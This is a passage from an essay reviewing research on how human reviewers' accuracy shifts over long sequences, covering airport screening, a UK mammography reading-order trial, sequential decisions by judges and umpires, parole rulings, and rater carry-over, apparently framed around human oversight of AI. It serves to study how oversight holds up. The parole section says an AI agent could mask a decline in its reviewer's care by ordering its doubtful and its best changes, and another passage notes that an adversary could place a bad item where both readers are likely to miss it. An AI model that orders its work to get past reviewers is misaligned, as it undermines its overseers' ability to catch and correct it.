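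Becker and colleagues addressed that question more directly. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar-looking Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback improved detection of the targets in the original 250, whether the added images came in one block, with a target in half of them, or were scattered through the task, with a target in every one. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%.

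When participants had to look for both T and O but the planted targets were all of one kind, only detection of that kind improved. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at objects resembling the planted kind, which may explain this, though they did not inspect more objects overall. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 18% to 12.5%. The narrow benefit is a serious limitation for airports, whose screeners must recognise many dissimilar threats. Someone who knew what the library of planted images contained could choose an object unlike anything in it.

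Becker and colleagues think their planted targets improved sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not. But false alarms were too rare for the team to calculate d′, and when they are that rare, a lower criterion can look like better sensitivity. The eye movements are better evidence, because a change in criterion alone would not direct people's gaze toward the right objects.

Planted targets were also far more common in these experiments than they are at airports. Counting planted targets, 17% to 40% of images in the first two experiments contained a target. An airport that plants a threat in one bag in 50 raises the proportion to only about 2%, the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 40% of weapons. Threat image projection at that rate is unlikely to eliminate the prevalence effect, but it may reduce it. The Airport Scanner results suggest that detection improves steeply as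 a type of item goes from almost never appearing to being in one bag in 100. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

Caruso and colleagues estimate that the criterion shifts by about one standard deviation more when people get feedback after every image, although the plausible range runs from 0.08 to 1.86. This seems to conflict with the success of the bursts, which also included feedback. The results probably differ because feedback shapes how often people expect to find a target. When targets are rare, feedback on every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing, whereas feedback confined to images with many targets leads them to expect more.

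Planted targets may help even without feedback. In the last experiment by Becker and colleagues, the most frequently planted target became easier to find whether or not participants received feedback. The less frequently planted target became easier to find only with feedback, perhaps because the messages revealed planted targets participants would otherwise have missed. Deliberately misleading feedback can also raise the hit rate. Peltier and Becker describe a study in which researchers told participants they had missed a target in 20% of the images they had correctly cleared. The participants then found more real targets, but again they also raised more false alarms.

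Under threat image projection, screeners get a message after every planted threat and every alarm on a bag without one, but not when they correctly clear a bag. If the system plants a threat in one bag in 50, a screener who flags a tenth of the other bags will see about five times as many messages saying that nothing was planted as messages about a planted threat. Hofer and Schwaninger did not test whether those messages make screeners more reluctant to flag the next bag.

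## Breast screening: a trial of reading order in 1.2 million women

Unlike airports, breast screening programmes eventually find out about many of their misses, because an overlooked cancer often causes symptoms within a few years. Researchers can therefore use screening records to study how well people review real cases over a long sitting, without planting test cases.

In England, two people separately examine every woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. These readers are radiologists, other doctors who specialise in breast disease, or radiographers with advanced training. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, the equivalent of blocking an item. When they disagree, a third reader or a group makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

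*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analyses a year of routine records for 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration cut that to 4.08%. The second reader alone flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme detected. Double reading therefore caught more cancers than a single reader would have and recalled fewer women, although the extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade.

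Software groups the mammograms taken on one machine in one day into a batch, typically from about 35 women. Both readers normally work through the batch in order of appointment, usually without a break.

### Testing opposite orders

If readers tire over a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least alert for the same women. If one of them read the batch in reverse, every woman near either end would have at least one fresh reader.

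The CO-OPS trial tested this idea. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, expected that a fresh reader would flag cancers that a tired colleague missed, that the two would disagree more often, and that arbitrators would then recall more of the women who had cancer. There were already hints that performance changed over a sitting. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had found in one centre's records that readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Records from eight centres suggested that readers working in opposite orders might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

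When a reader opened a new batch, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, the first forwards and the second backwards, or the first backwards and the second forwards. Because some same-order batches ran backwards, readers could not tell which group a batch belonged to. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported results for 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. The 360 readers worked at 46 centres, and the trial ran for a year at almost all of them.

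| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.11 to 0.02 |

Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no reliable difference to any of these outcomes. It did not help even with the first five and last five women in each batch, where one reader should have been much fresher than the other, and it did not help in the first batch of the day or in later ones. Readers departed from the planned procedure for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, for example by going back to an earlier case. The researchers kept these women in the analysis, which may have slightly diluted any real effect.

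The trial was a weak test of whether readers tire, however. Suppose that each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, that their misses are independent, and that arbitrators recall every woman whose cancer either reader flagged. If both readers work in the same order, they both miss 1% of the early cancers and 4% of the late ones, an average of 2.5%. If they work in opposite orders, they both miss 2% throughout. More generally, if the miss rates in the two halves are a and b, reversing one reader's order saves a share of cancers equal to

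½(a − b)²

In this example, the extra detections amount to 0.5% of cancers. About one woman in a hundred has cancer, so this is one extra detection for every 20,000 women, a tenth of the smallest difference the trial was large enough to detect. Fatigue could therefore have doubled each reader's miss rate without visibly changing the result.

Following individual readers through a batch gives better evidence. The first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

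That fall did not produce more disagreements when the readers worked in opposite orders. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this is because readers have different thresholds and are good at spotting different abnormalities. The extra women one reader recalls at the start of a batch may not be the ones a fresh colleague would have recalled.

### Two hundred cases without a long break

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to show, but many readers go straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined such batches into sessions that ended only when a reader entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. They followed performance over as many as 200 consecutive cases, more than two hours' work for most readers. The analysis covered 1,069,566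 women from the trial and used only the first reader's decisions. To estimate missed cancers as well as detected ones, the researchers also used three years of follow-up, in which another 2,046 women developed symptoms that led to a cancer diagnosis.

Neither the number of cancers detected nor the hit rate ("sensitivity" in medical papers) changed reliably over the 200 cases. The recall rate, adjusted for the women's age and whether they had attended before, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 recalls a year. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

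Breaks partly reversed the decline in recall rate. Readers started with a rate of about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, and 4.7% after any break of 20 minutes or more. In both cases, the rate fell again as the session went on.

In the trial's opposite-order batches, recalls fell and reading sped up over a session whether readers went forwards or backwards, so the order of the women cannot explain the pattern. The researchers also compared sessions of similar length, in case quick readers who recall few women choose longer sessions, and found the same decline.

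### Why fewer recalls cost few cancers

Calculated d′ did not change reliably during a session, while the criterion rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to a shorter search and a higher criterion, the same two changes that occur when targets are rare. At the start of a session, readers recall many women whose mammograms show only minimal signs of cancer. Few of these women have the disease, so readers who become slightly stricter spare many healthy women further tests and miss few cancers.

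Readers may still have detected fewer cancers as they worked through more cases. The published estimate is that every five further cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, this comes to about 8% fewer cancers detected, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more.

A rise in the criterion alone would produce a loss within that range. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives figures from the same trial which imply that first readers flagged about 74% of the cancers found at screening or in the next three years. The drop in recalls implies that their false-alarm rate fell from about 3.9% to 2.5%. If d′ stayed the same and the two bell curves had equal spread, the hit rate would fall from 74% to 67%. If cancers varied more than cancer-free scans in how suspicious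 they looked, by as much as Sterchi and colleagues assumed for prohibited items in baggage, the hit rate would fall to 70%. The English data are too imprecise to rule out either figure.

Norwegian records do show a small loss in performance. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. The hit and false-alarm rates below come from their adjusted estimates, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates using the standard formulas.

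| Position since the last break of 15 minutes or more | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists became more reluctant to flag a mammogram, which raised the miss rate from 11.4% to 15.2%. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue barely changed. The true miss rates were higher, because Backmann and colleagues had no data on cancers that both radiologists missed.

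Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer two reasons why cancer detection fell in Norway but apparently not in England. English readers may have started with a lower threshold for flagging a mammogram, so raising it affected fewer women with cancer. They also spent longer on each case, and faster reading accounted for about 17% of the Norwegian decline in detected cancers. The first reason is doubtful because the Norwegian radiologists began with a higher false-alarm rate than the English readers, 5.2% against about 3.9%. But the programmes are hard to compare. Norway screens women every two years and England every three, and in Norway even a score of "probably benign" flags a mammogram for discussion.

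It is also possible that the two countries do not differ. Norwegian radiologists detected 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position and 3.6 at the 200th. This fall of about 10% is close to the estimated 8% fall in England, which was too uncertain to count as a reliable decline.

The loss looks much larger in the unadjusted Norwegian figures. Radiologists caught 93.2% of cancers in the first three positions and 83.7% after the 66th. Part of this gap probably arose because staff had alerted radiologists to suspicious mammograms, and the radiologists read those first. Cancers were about twice as common in the first three positions as in the late ones. When radiologists opened a single examination on its own, they correctly flagged a cancer nearly 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% overall. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three positions out of their adjusted estimates.

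American data suggest that part of the change happens too quickly to be fatigue. In *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading*, Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) studied 121,652 examinations that used digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of image slices. After adjustment, the false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% to 9.4% after three examinations, while the hit rate did not change significantly. They attribute this to perceptual adaptation, in which the visual system adjusts to the typical appearance of the images. An editorial described in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* says that readers may also be calibrating their decision threshold.

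### Where readers do decline

Laboratory studies have found much larger drops in detection by radiologists. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six experiments in which readers worked through sets of 27 to 100 cases. The hit rate for lung nodules fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays. For mammograms, the hit rate did not fall reliably over 50 cases and rose by 15 points over 27 cases.

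In the CT experiment, readers gave the lowest score to 10% of the scans with nodules in the first 25 cases and to 41% in the last 25. They had probably overlooked these nodules, since a reader who noticed a nodule but had doubts about it would be more likely to give an intermediate score. Rarity cannot explain the decline in detection, because half the scans contained a nodule. The pace may have contributed, because the images scrolled past at a fixed speed and readers whose attention wandered could not slow them down. Busy airport screeners, who also had little control over their pace, showed a similar but much smaller decline.

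These experiments were not designed to measure fatigue, and most used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have come later in some sets. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

Tired readers do not necessarily become less accurate. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) had 45 English readers work through 40 tomosynthesis cases at their own speed, which took just under two hours. Those who worked without a break reported more fatigue, and their blinks grew longer, a common sign of tiredness. Overall accuracy was 87% with or without a break. Among those without a break, the median hit rate was 100% in the first 20 cases and 90% in the last 20, but in such a small set the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random.

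Even experienced breast readers may become less accurate after fewer cases when each case contains more images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that English readers' overall accuracy tended to fall when they read more than 50 MRI scans in one batch.

### How far the result applies to other reviewers

English breast readers work under unusually good conditions. Each must read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test. Every month, their centres review the cancers that appear between screenings, so readers can learn from the ones they missed. They spend as long as they need on each case, within the limits of a heavy workload, and largely choose when to rest. They may also care more about finding a cancer than someone approving routine requests cares about finding a bad request. The trial did not vary any of these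 conditions, so it cannot show which of them protected the readers.

The trial also had no adversary trying to get cancers past the readers. The women appeared in order of appointment, cancers could fall anywhere in a batch, and the trial measured the average effect over all positions. An adversary who could choose the position would look for the one where both readers are most likely to miss a bad item. In the earlier example, in which readers miss 10% of cancers early in a batch and 20% late, using opposite orders reduces the average share that both miss only from 2.5% to 2%. But for a bad item at the end of the batch, it reduces the chance that both miss it from 4% to 2%.

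Opposite orders might therefore be more useful against deliberate placement than they were in ordinary screening. They don't protect the middle of a batch, which both readers reach at about the same point. Some readers in the trial also found them inconvenient because they had to reverse the paperwork.

There is some evidence that a deliberately chosen order can affect accuracy. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. When the images were ordered from least to most dense breast tissue instead of randomly, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading time fell from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds per case. The effect on accuracy was small, and the researchers chose an order they hoped would help and did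 not look for one that would do harm.

The second reader was also often not independent. Software hid the first reader's decision at only 16 of the 46 centres, and at the others the second reader could look it up. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Some second readers were apparently copying recalls, so cases that might have gone to arbitration could skip it. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time whether or not the decision was visible. Centres that hid decisions may have differed in other ways, but the comparison does not suggest that second readers copied clearances.

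Copying is unlikely to explain the trial's result. At the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, readers also detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two viewed cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The analysis of 200 consecutive cases avoided the problem by using only first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy.

Showing second readers the first reader's decision may do more harm in other programmes. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The programme caught 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first decision and 76% when they could, which suggests that some of them did copy the first reader's decision not to recall. Advice from software can have a stronger effect. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence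 reader performance on mammography*, the median hit rate dropped by 32 percentage points when an AI system failed to flag a cancer.

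## Judges, loan officers and umpires: does the last decision affect the next?

Breast-screening researchers followed readers over dozens or hundreds of cases, but a sequence effect can also occur from one decision to the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges in the United States, bank loan officers in India and umpires in American professional baseball. In all three groups, people who had just said yes were slightly less likely to say yes again.

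The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens itself out in the short run, so that a coin that has landed heads three times is "due" for tails. A judge who thinks this way and has just granted asylum twice will expect the third applicant to have a weaker claim. If cases arrive in random order, that expectation is wrong, because the last case carries no information about the next.

The researchers therefore estimated how much the chance of a yes changed when the previous decision was a yes instead of a no. For an unbiased person facing randomly ordered cases, the change should be zero. Lenient people complicate the estimate because they say yes often, so they tend to follow one yes with another. For the judges and loan officers, the researchers adjusted for how often each person said yes in other cases.

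### Three kinds of decision

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. They heard about two asylum cases a day, and a hearing typically lasted several hours, far slower work than screening bags. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order they arrive. A surge of refugees from one war could still produce a run of similar claims, but that would make neighbouring decisions more alike, and the researchers found they were less alike.

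Across all these decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect grew as the researchers narrowed the sample. It was 1.1 points once they left out judges who granted or denied nearly every claim of a given type, and 1.6 points when the two cases also fell on the same day. It reached 3.3 points when both applicants had also applied in the same way, either on their own initiative or after immigration officers had caught them. This last estimate is based on 23,990 decisions, about a sixth of the total.

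The loan officers were in an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran for another purpose. In each session, an officer read six real loan applications from a bank's files, in an order set by the experimenters' software, and approved or rejected each one. The bank already knew which borrowers had repaid. The data cover 188 officers and 9,168 decisions. The officers had trouble telling good loans from bad. They approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

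Officers worked under one of three pay schemes. Under flat pay, they earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. The other two schemes rewarded accuracy, and the stricter one deducted 100 rupees for approving a bad loan. Under flat pay, officers were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Under the other two schemes, the previous decision had no reliable effect.

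Of the three groups, umpires made the most decisions, and their mistakes were the best recorded. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through a zone defined by the rules and a ball if it did not. Cameras in every stadium recorded where each pitch crossed the plate to within a square centimetre. Chen and colleagues used 1.5 million of these calls from 2008 to 2012. Pitchers do not choose their pitches at random, so the researchers compared calls on pitches with the same location, speed and spin. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike.

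In the table, "approval" means a grant of asylum, an approved loan or a called strike. The second column compares decisions after one approval with decisions after one rejection, and the third does the same for two approvals or two rejections in a row.

| Decisions | Fall after one approval (points) | Fall after two approvals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, all | 0.5 | not reported |
| Asylum, narrowest group | 3.3 | 5.5 |
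| Loans, flat pay | 8.1 | not reported |
| Loans, all pay schemes | not reported | 7.5 |
| Umpires, all calls | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Umpires, no swing between the two pitches | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| The same, pitch near the edge of the zone | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| The same, obvious pitch | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A fall of a few points changes fewer decisions than one might expect. If b is the fall after an approval and a is the overall approval rate, the share of decisions that come out differently because of the previous one is

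2ba(1 − a)

By this estimate, the previous decision changed the outcome in 1.6% of decisions for the narrowest group of asylum cases, about 0.2% for the full set, and 2.6% of loan decisions under flat pay. The loan officers were right only about two-thirds of the time, so roughly a third of their changed decisions went from wrong to right, and the net loss of accuracy was less than one percentage point.

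The differences between judges were far larger than the effect of a case's place in the queue. Over the same four years in the New York court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three granted it in more than 80%.

### Where the effect weakens

Clear evidence nearly removes the effect. Umpires called 99% of obvious pitches correctly, and the previous call shifted the next by only 0.2 percentage points. For pitches within an inch and a half of the edge, where umpires were right only 60% of the time, the shift was about 15 times as large. The errors leaned away from the previous call. Difficulty explains part of this result, since people make more errors on hard cases, but difficulty alone would produce errors in both directions.

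The effect was also smaller among experienced asylum judges, at 1.6 points for those with at least eight years on the bench and 4.8 points for the rest. It shrank over individual judges' careers, and more accurate umpires were less prone to it.

The effect was weaker when more time passed between decisions. For judges, it was about half as large when the previous case had been on an earlier day. It was also weaker when reviewers spent longer on the current case. For loan officers, the published coefficients imply a fall of about 13 points for a file read for one minute and about 3 points for a file read for three. But the officers chose how long to read, so more careful officers may have both read longer and been less biased.

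Under flat pay, loan officers with moderate approval rates were 22.5 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. The drop was about 5 points under each of the schemes that rewarded accuracy. The 22.5-point figure is based on only about 300 decisions. Pressure without a financial reward did not reduce the effect among umpires, who showed slightly more of it at decisive moments in a game.

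The previous decision had almost no effect on people who nearly always give the same answer. In the narrowest asylum group, the grant rate fell by 6.8 percentage points for judges who granted between 30% and 70% of comparable claims and by roughly zero for the others.

### Expectation, contrast or quota

Chen and colleagues explain these patterns by adapting a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a judge believes that 30% of claims deserve asylum, but imagines drawing them from an urn of ten, three good and seven bad, without putting any back. After granting one claim, the judge expects a 22% chance that the next is good (two of the remaining nine), compared with 33% (three of nine) after denying one. In general, the two chances differ by 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the imagined urn. The model gives a judge who understands randomness an infinitely large urn, so the difference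 disappears.

The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence in the case. If the evidence is strong, the expectation hardly matters, which fits the results for obvious pitches. This process would also explain why experienced judges show less bias even if they understand chance no better than newcomers, because they may learn more from the evidence, or think they do.

Contrast with the previous case could produce the same pattern of decisions as the gambler's fallacy. Under the gambler's fallacy, a judge expects the next decision to differ before opening the file, while under contrast, the judge compares the two cases after seeing both. The researchers tested for contrast by checking whether approval was less likely after an outstanding case than after one that had barely passed. Among judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once the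 previous decision was taken into account.

That favours the gambler's fallacy, but not decisively. The measures of quality were noisy, which can hide a real influence. Umpires were also somewhat more likely to make the opposite call on the next pitch after an obvious strike than after a doubtful one, as would be expected from a contrast effect. Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out contrast effects.

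The quota explanation is easier to test. Someone who means to approve three in ten must become stricter after a run of approvals, but the order of recent decisions should make no difference. A grant followed by a denial uses up as much of the quota as a denial followed by a grant. Yet judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, and only 0.8 points less likely after a grant and then a denial. Umpires also reacted more to the latest call.

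Among loan officers, an approval two files back lowered the chance of approving the next by 6.9 points and an approval in the last file by 3.2, so the recency argument cannot rule out quotas for them. They had no quota to meet, however, because they knew that their decisions would not affect any real loan. Their behaviour is harder to interpret because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. In those sessions, the chance of a good loan was 60% after a good one and 80% after a bad one, so an officer who had worked this out would have been right to expect reversals. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone did, because officers had been told that the files came at random from a large pool, and because those paid for accuracy had the most reason to exploit the pattern but showed the least sign of doing so.

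The effect was larger after correct calls (1.8 points) than after incorrect ones (0.7 points). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that umpires make up for a bad call against one team by favouring it on the next pitch, which should make the effect strongest after mistakes.

### What a run of approvals does

In these three studies, a person who had just approved several items became slightly less likely to approve the next. This is the opposite of one worry about human oversight, that a reviewer who has passed ten harmless items will pass the eleventh without much thought. The direction of the effect depends on the task, however. When people rate images or other material, their judgments often drift toward the previous one.

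Even the effect found here would be hard to notice in a reviewer who approves most items. If a is the reviewer's usual approval rate and b is the gap between the approval rates after a rejection and after an approval, the chance of approving the next item falls by b(1 − a) after an approval and rises by ba after a rejection. With a at 90% and b at 3.3 percentage points, the chance is 89.7% after an approval and 93% after a rejection. Most decisions follow an approval, so most barely change. This calculation also keeps b at 3.3 points, but judges with lopsided approval rates showed almost no effect. Someone who approves 97% of permission prompts has a more lopsided rate than any judge in the narrowest asylum group.

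The judges, loan officers and umpires also considered each case. The judges held hearings, and the umpires watched every pitch. A run of approvals might well encourage a reviewer to stop reading, and none of the three settings resembles one in which that has happened.

### The Israeli parole boards

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) report a much larger effect in a better-known study of judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, and attribute it to fatigue. They analysed 1,112 rulings made on 50 days over ten months by eight Israeli judges who chaired parole boards. Most rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. The judges refused 64% of the requests, counting postponements as refusals.

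A judge heard about 23 contested cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, with two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of each session, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that making a series of decisions uses up judges' mental resources, so they fall back on the easiest answer, in this case refusal, which left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and the written decisions for favourable rulings were nearly twice as long. The number of cases already heard predicted refusals better than the number of minutes worked, which suggested that making decisions tired judges more than time spent working did. However, the two measures were so closely related that it was hard to separate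 their effects.

The argument depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. According to Danziger and colleagues, cases were heard in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the proceedings. The judge chose when to break but did not know the details of the next case. Prisoners at the start and end of a session had similar criminal records and had served similar terms, and the pattern remained after adjustment for these and other factors.

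The fall to zero also depends partly on how much of each session is plotted. The well-known graph shows the first 95% of cases in each session. If it showed only the first 80%, the drop would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65. Of the 16 board members the researchers surveyed, 15 thought that order and outcome were unrelated.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same journal later that year. They had spoken to people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they adjusted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer, but they did not report whether it was as steep. Glöckner (2016), who summarises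 the exchange in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thinks it unlikely that it was.

Glöckner then showed that a decline could appear even with cases in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes. Of 10,000 cases, 36% deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and the others 5.2, as in the real data. The judge worked in one-hour sessions. If the next case would run past the hour, the judge left it for the start of the next session.

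This judge appears to grow harsher as each session goes on. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. About 13% of the cases heard at that point are therefore favourable, far below the true rate of 36%. The long cases left over are heard first in the next session, which raises the success rate there and makes it look as if a meal had made the judge more lenient.

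The simulation requires the judge, or a clerk, to estimate roughly how long the next case will take. The thickness of the file might indicate this, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no advance information. Glöckner therefore tried a version without foresight, in which the judge stops only after running over time. A decline of about 15 points still appeared when he dropped the last 5% of each session, as he understood the original analysis to have done, and made neighbouring rulings slightly more alike.

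He estimates that such artefacts could explain a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. They don't explain the whole pattern, because his simulated sessions opened with a success rate of about 45%, not the observed 65%, and postponed cases cannot easily account for the high rate at the start of the day. Some of the rest may be due to prisoners with lawyers going first, and some to real fatigue. The data's providers did not allow its release, so nobody outside the original team could settle the question.

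Parole judges who had ruled favourably more often earlier in the day were more likely to do so again, whereas asylum judges leaned away from their last decision. The two results are compatible because the parole figure covers all the earlier rulings that day, not only the last one. A day with many strong cases would produce the parole pattern even if no ruling influenced another.

Whoever arranges a docket can make the decisions of a judge who isn't tired look like the result of fatigue, even without meaning to mislead, by putting the stronger cases first or ending each session when a long case comes up. An AI agent could similarly hide a real decline in its reviewer's care by submitting its doubtful changes early and its best ones late.

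### Testing decision fatigue in health care

The parole study made decision fatigue famous. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. The hypothesis allows for tired people approving either more or less, because the easier choice depends on the task. A parole judge can save effort by refusing, a radiologist by clearing the image, and a programmer by clicking "approve".

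The fatigue explanation for the parole rulings drew support from laboratory work on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. That support weakened when 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment with 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Glöckner puts the fall in favorable parole rulings at nearly two standard deviations. That is a very large gap, even if work is more tiring than an experiment.

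Studies of medical staff have given mixed results. The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* describes research in which surgeons were 33% less likely to schedule an operation for patients seen toward the end of a shift. It also reports that in a review of 82 studies by Maier and colleagues, 45% of the statistical tests found significant decision fatigue, far more than the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce. But a count of significant tests does not show how large the effect is, and researchers are more likely to publish positive findings than null ones. The order in which clinics book patients may also depend on how ill they are, which is the same problem as with the parole docket.

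*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis in a registered report. This format avoids selective publication because a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before anyone knows the result. According to the blog Risely, the study analysed 231,076 calls in which 174 nurses decided how urgently a patient needed care. That is over 200 times as many decisions as in the parole study. It found no evidence of decision fatigue. Declutter The Mind's *Decision Fatigue* adds that the statistical analysis favoured the absence of an effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

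The study is the best single test of the hypothesis so far, and it casts doubt on a general decline after many decisions. It does not settle what happens in other kinds of review. A telephone nurse talks with a caller who answers questions and expects advice, which may hold attention better than a list of similar requests on a screen.

How much a person has to handle at once may matter more than how many decisions they have already made. Handel (2026) compared emergency physicians with themselves under different levels of mental load. Physicians admitted 28% more patients to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest, for the same kind of patient. Overloaded physicians also ordered more tests overall but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones, and were less certain of their diagnoses. Busy airport screeners, by contrast, sent fewer bags for a hand search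 as a session went on. A physician in doubt can pass the decision to someone else by admitting the patient, whereas a screener with a queue finishes sooner by clearing the bag.

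## Rating and labelling in batches: carry-over and agreement by default

Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires leaned slightly away from their previous decision. People who rate, grade or label items in batches sometimes do the same, but they often lean toward it. Their work is closer in pace to reviewing AI output, since a batch can hold dozens or hundreds of short items. Some of this work also directly shapes AI systems, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in a rater's condition during a session may distort these judgments, and that training may pass the distortion on to the model.

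### The pull of the previous image

Serial dependence is a form of assimilation in which an object looks more like similar objects seen in the last few seconds than it really is. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* explains that this is normally useful because objects rarely change from one moment to the next, so blending the present view with the recent past smooths over blinks and shadows. But in a stack of unrelated medical images, the same blending can cause mistakes.

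Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, tested this on 15 radiologists at a conference, 13 of whom finished. They drew three blob-like shapes and added intermediate shapes between them to make a closed loop of 147. A radiologist saw one shape for half a second, laid over a section of a real mammogram, and then adjusted a second shape until it matched. Each radiologist did this 255 times, with the shapes in random order.

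Twelve of the 13 gave answers that leaned toward the previous shape. When two successive shapes were fairly similar, the answer moved about 13% of the distance from the present shape toward the last one. Within the range the researchers used for this estimate, that is a shift of at most 2.2 steps around the loop, compared with an average error of 9.2 steps. When the researchers sorted the shapes into three broad classes, wrong answers fell into the previous shape's class more often than chance, by 8 percentage points. Students with no medical training showed nearly the same pull. To check for statistical artefacts, the researchers also tested whether the next shape, which nobody had yet seen, predicted the answer, and found that it did not.

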